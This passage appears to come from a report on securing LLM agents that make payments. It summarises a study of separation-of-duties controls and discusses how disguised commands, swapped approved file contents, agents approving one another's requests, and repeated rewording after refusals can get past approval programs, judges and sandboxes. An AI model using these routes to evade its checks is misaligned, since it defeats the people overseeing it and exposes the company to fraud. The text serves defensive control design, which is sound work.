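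*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) tests a system that divides the handling of an agent's actions among four components. A planner proposes an action, a fixed program approves or refuses it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log. The 313 test cases included ordinary tasks, openly dangerous commands and attempts to disguise a forbidden command.

The share of runnable disguised commands that got through fell from 98.3% with no controls to 7.7% with all controls in place. Separating the duties was only part of the protection. Much of the last improvement, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from a sandbox, an operating-system barrier that limits the files an agent can change.

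The costs were:

- The arrangement blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). If the company's checks held correct payments at that rate, the clerk would need about 110 hours a month to review them. Jing traced the blocks to a mismatch in which the approval program allowed some folders that the sandbox didn't, so better configuration might remove many of them.
- The approval program used no model tokens, while asking a commercial model to decide cost $0.22 on average. For 10,000 payments, that would be $2,200 a month. The most expensive model cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest.
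- When two to eight processes wrote to the log at once, 10% to 31% of the records disappeared. A lock that allows one write at a time stopped this but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

Jing also tested three models with only an instruction to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, and no other control. They let through 90% to 100% of the disguised commands, counting any request for approval as granted because the agent might approve it itself. Two of the models blocked none of 30 legitimate tasks, but by the rule of three, the true rate at which they block such tasks could be as high as 10%, close to the 11.1% figure.

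An early version of the system checked only the description of an approved action, so an attacker could get approval for a harmless file and then swap its contents. When the system checked the exact contents again just before execution, it blocked 90% of attacks on approvals, up from 61%. A payment approval should likewise cover one payee, one account and one amount, and it should work only once. Otherwise an agent could change the account number after the clerk clicks "approve", or use the same approval to pay twice.

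Jing repeats a warning from an industry analysis that separation of duties fails when agents can approve one another's requests. A maker-checker rule bars people from approving their own payments, but an agent may be able to get around it by asking a second agent to approve. The second agent has a separate login, so the log shows a maker and a checker even though the first agent effectively approved its own payment. Anthropic explains that the second agent might comply because an instruction delegated by another agent arrives where a user's request normally would, so it looks authorised. The company can avoid this by sending payments to the checker through the payment system and giving no agent the power to instruct the checker or change its rules.

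The study has limits. Jing worked alone, on one computer, and didn't test agents that cooperate to get around the controls. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. A run on the real one gave a similar rate, 5 of 66, but the simulation hadn't predicted any of the five commands that succeeded.

### Fraud and deliberate evasion

The payments calculation assumes that errors are accidental. The look-up misses 30% of the errors that get past the judge because some supplier records are missing or out of date, and the agent has no reason to target those suppliers. But a fraudster who learns that the look-up can't check new suppliers will pose as one, and the joint miss rate on those payments may be close to 100% while the average stays at 15%. The monograph on financial stability makes this point more generally by treating each quantity in its calculations as something an attacker can choose.

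A fraudster can also get around the safeguards by waiting until the first small batch has gone through, keeping each payment below the cap, and varying the details so that no error seems to recur. The rule of three doesn't help either, because a test with planted accidents doesn't include attempts by someone looking for a gap in the checks.

An agent trying to get a payment through can also learn from refusals. Suppose each reworded version of a bad payment has an independent 50% chance of passing the judge. With three attempts, the agent succeeds 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), so a rule that stops it after three refusals in a row is usually too late. After one refusal on a large payment, the company could require a person to approve any further attempt.

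The company should guard against fraud with limits that hold whatever the error rate. It can confirm every new or changed account by calling a number already on file, and keep the agent from editing supplier records. A daily cap on payments to new accounts doesn't prevent fraud, but it limits how much the company can lose. To find gaps, the company can ask people who know how the checks work to try to get a false invoice paid. It can report the results separately from the miss rate for accidental errors.
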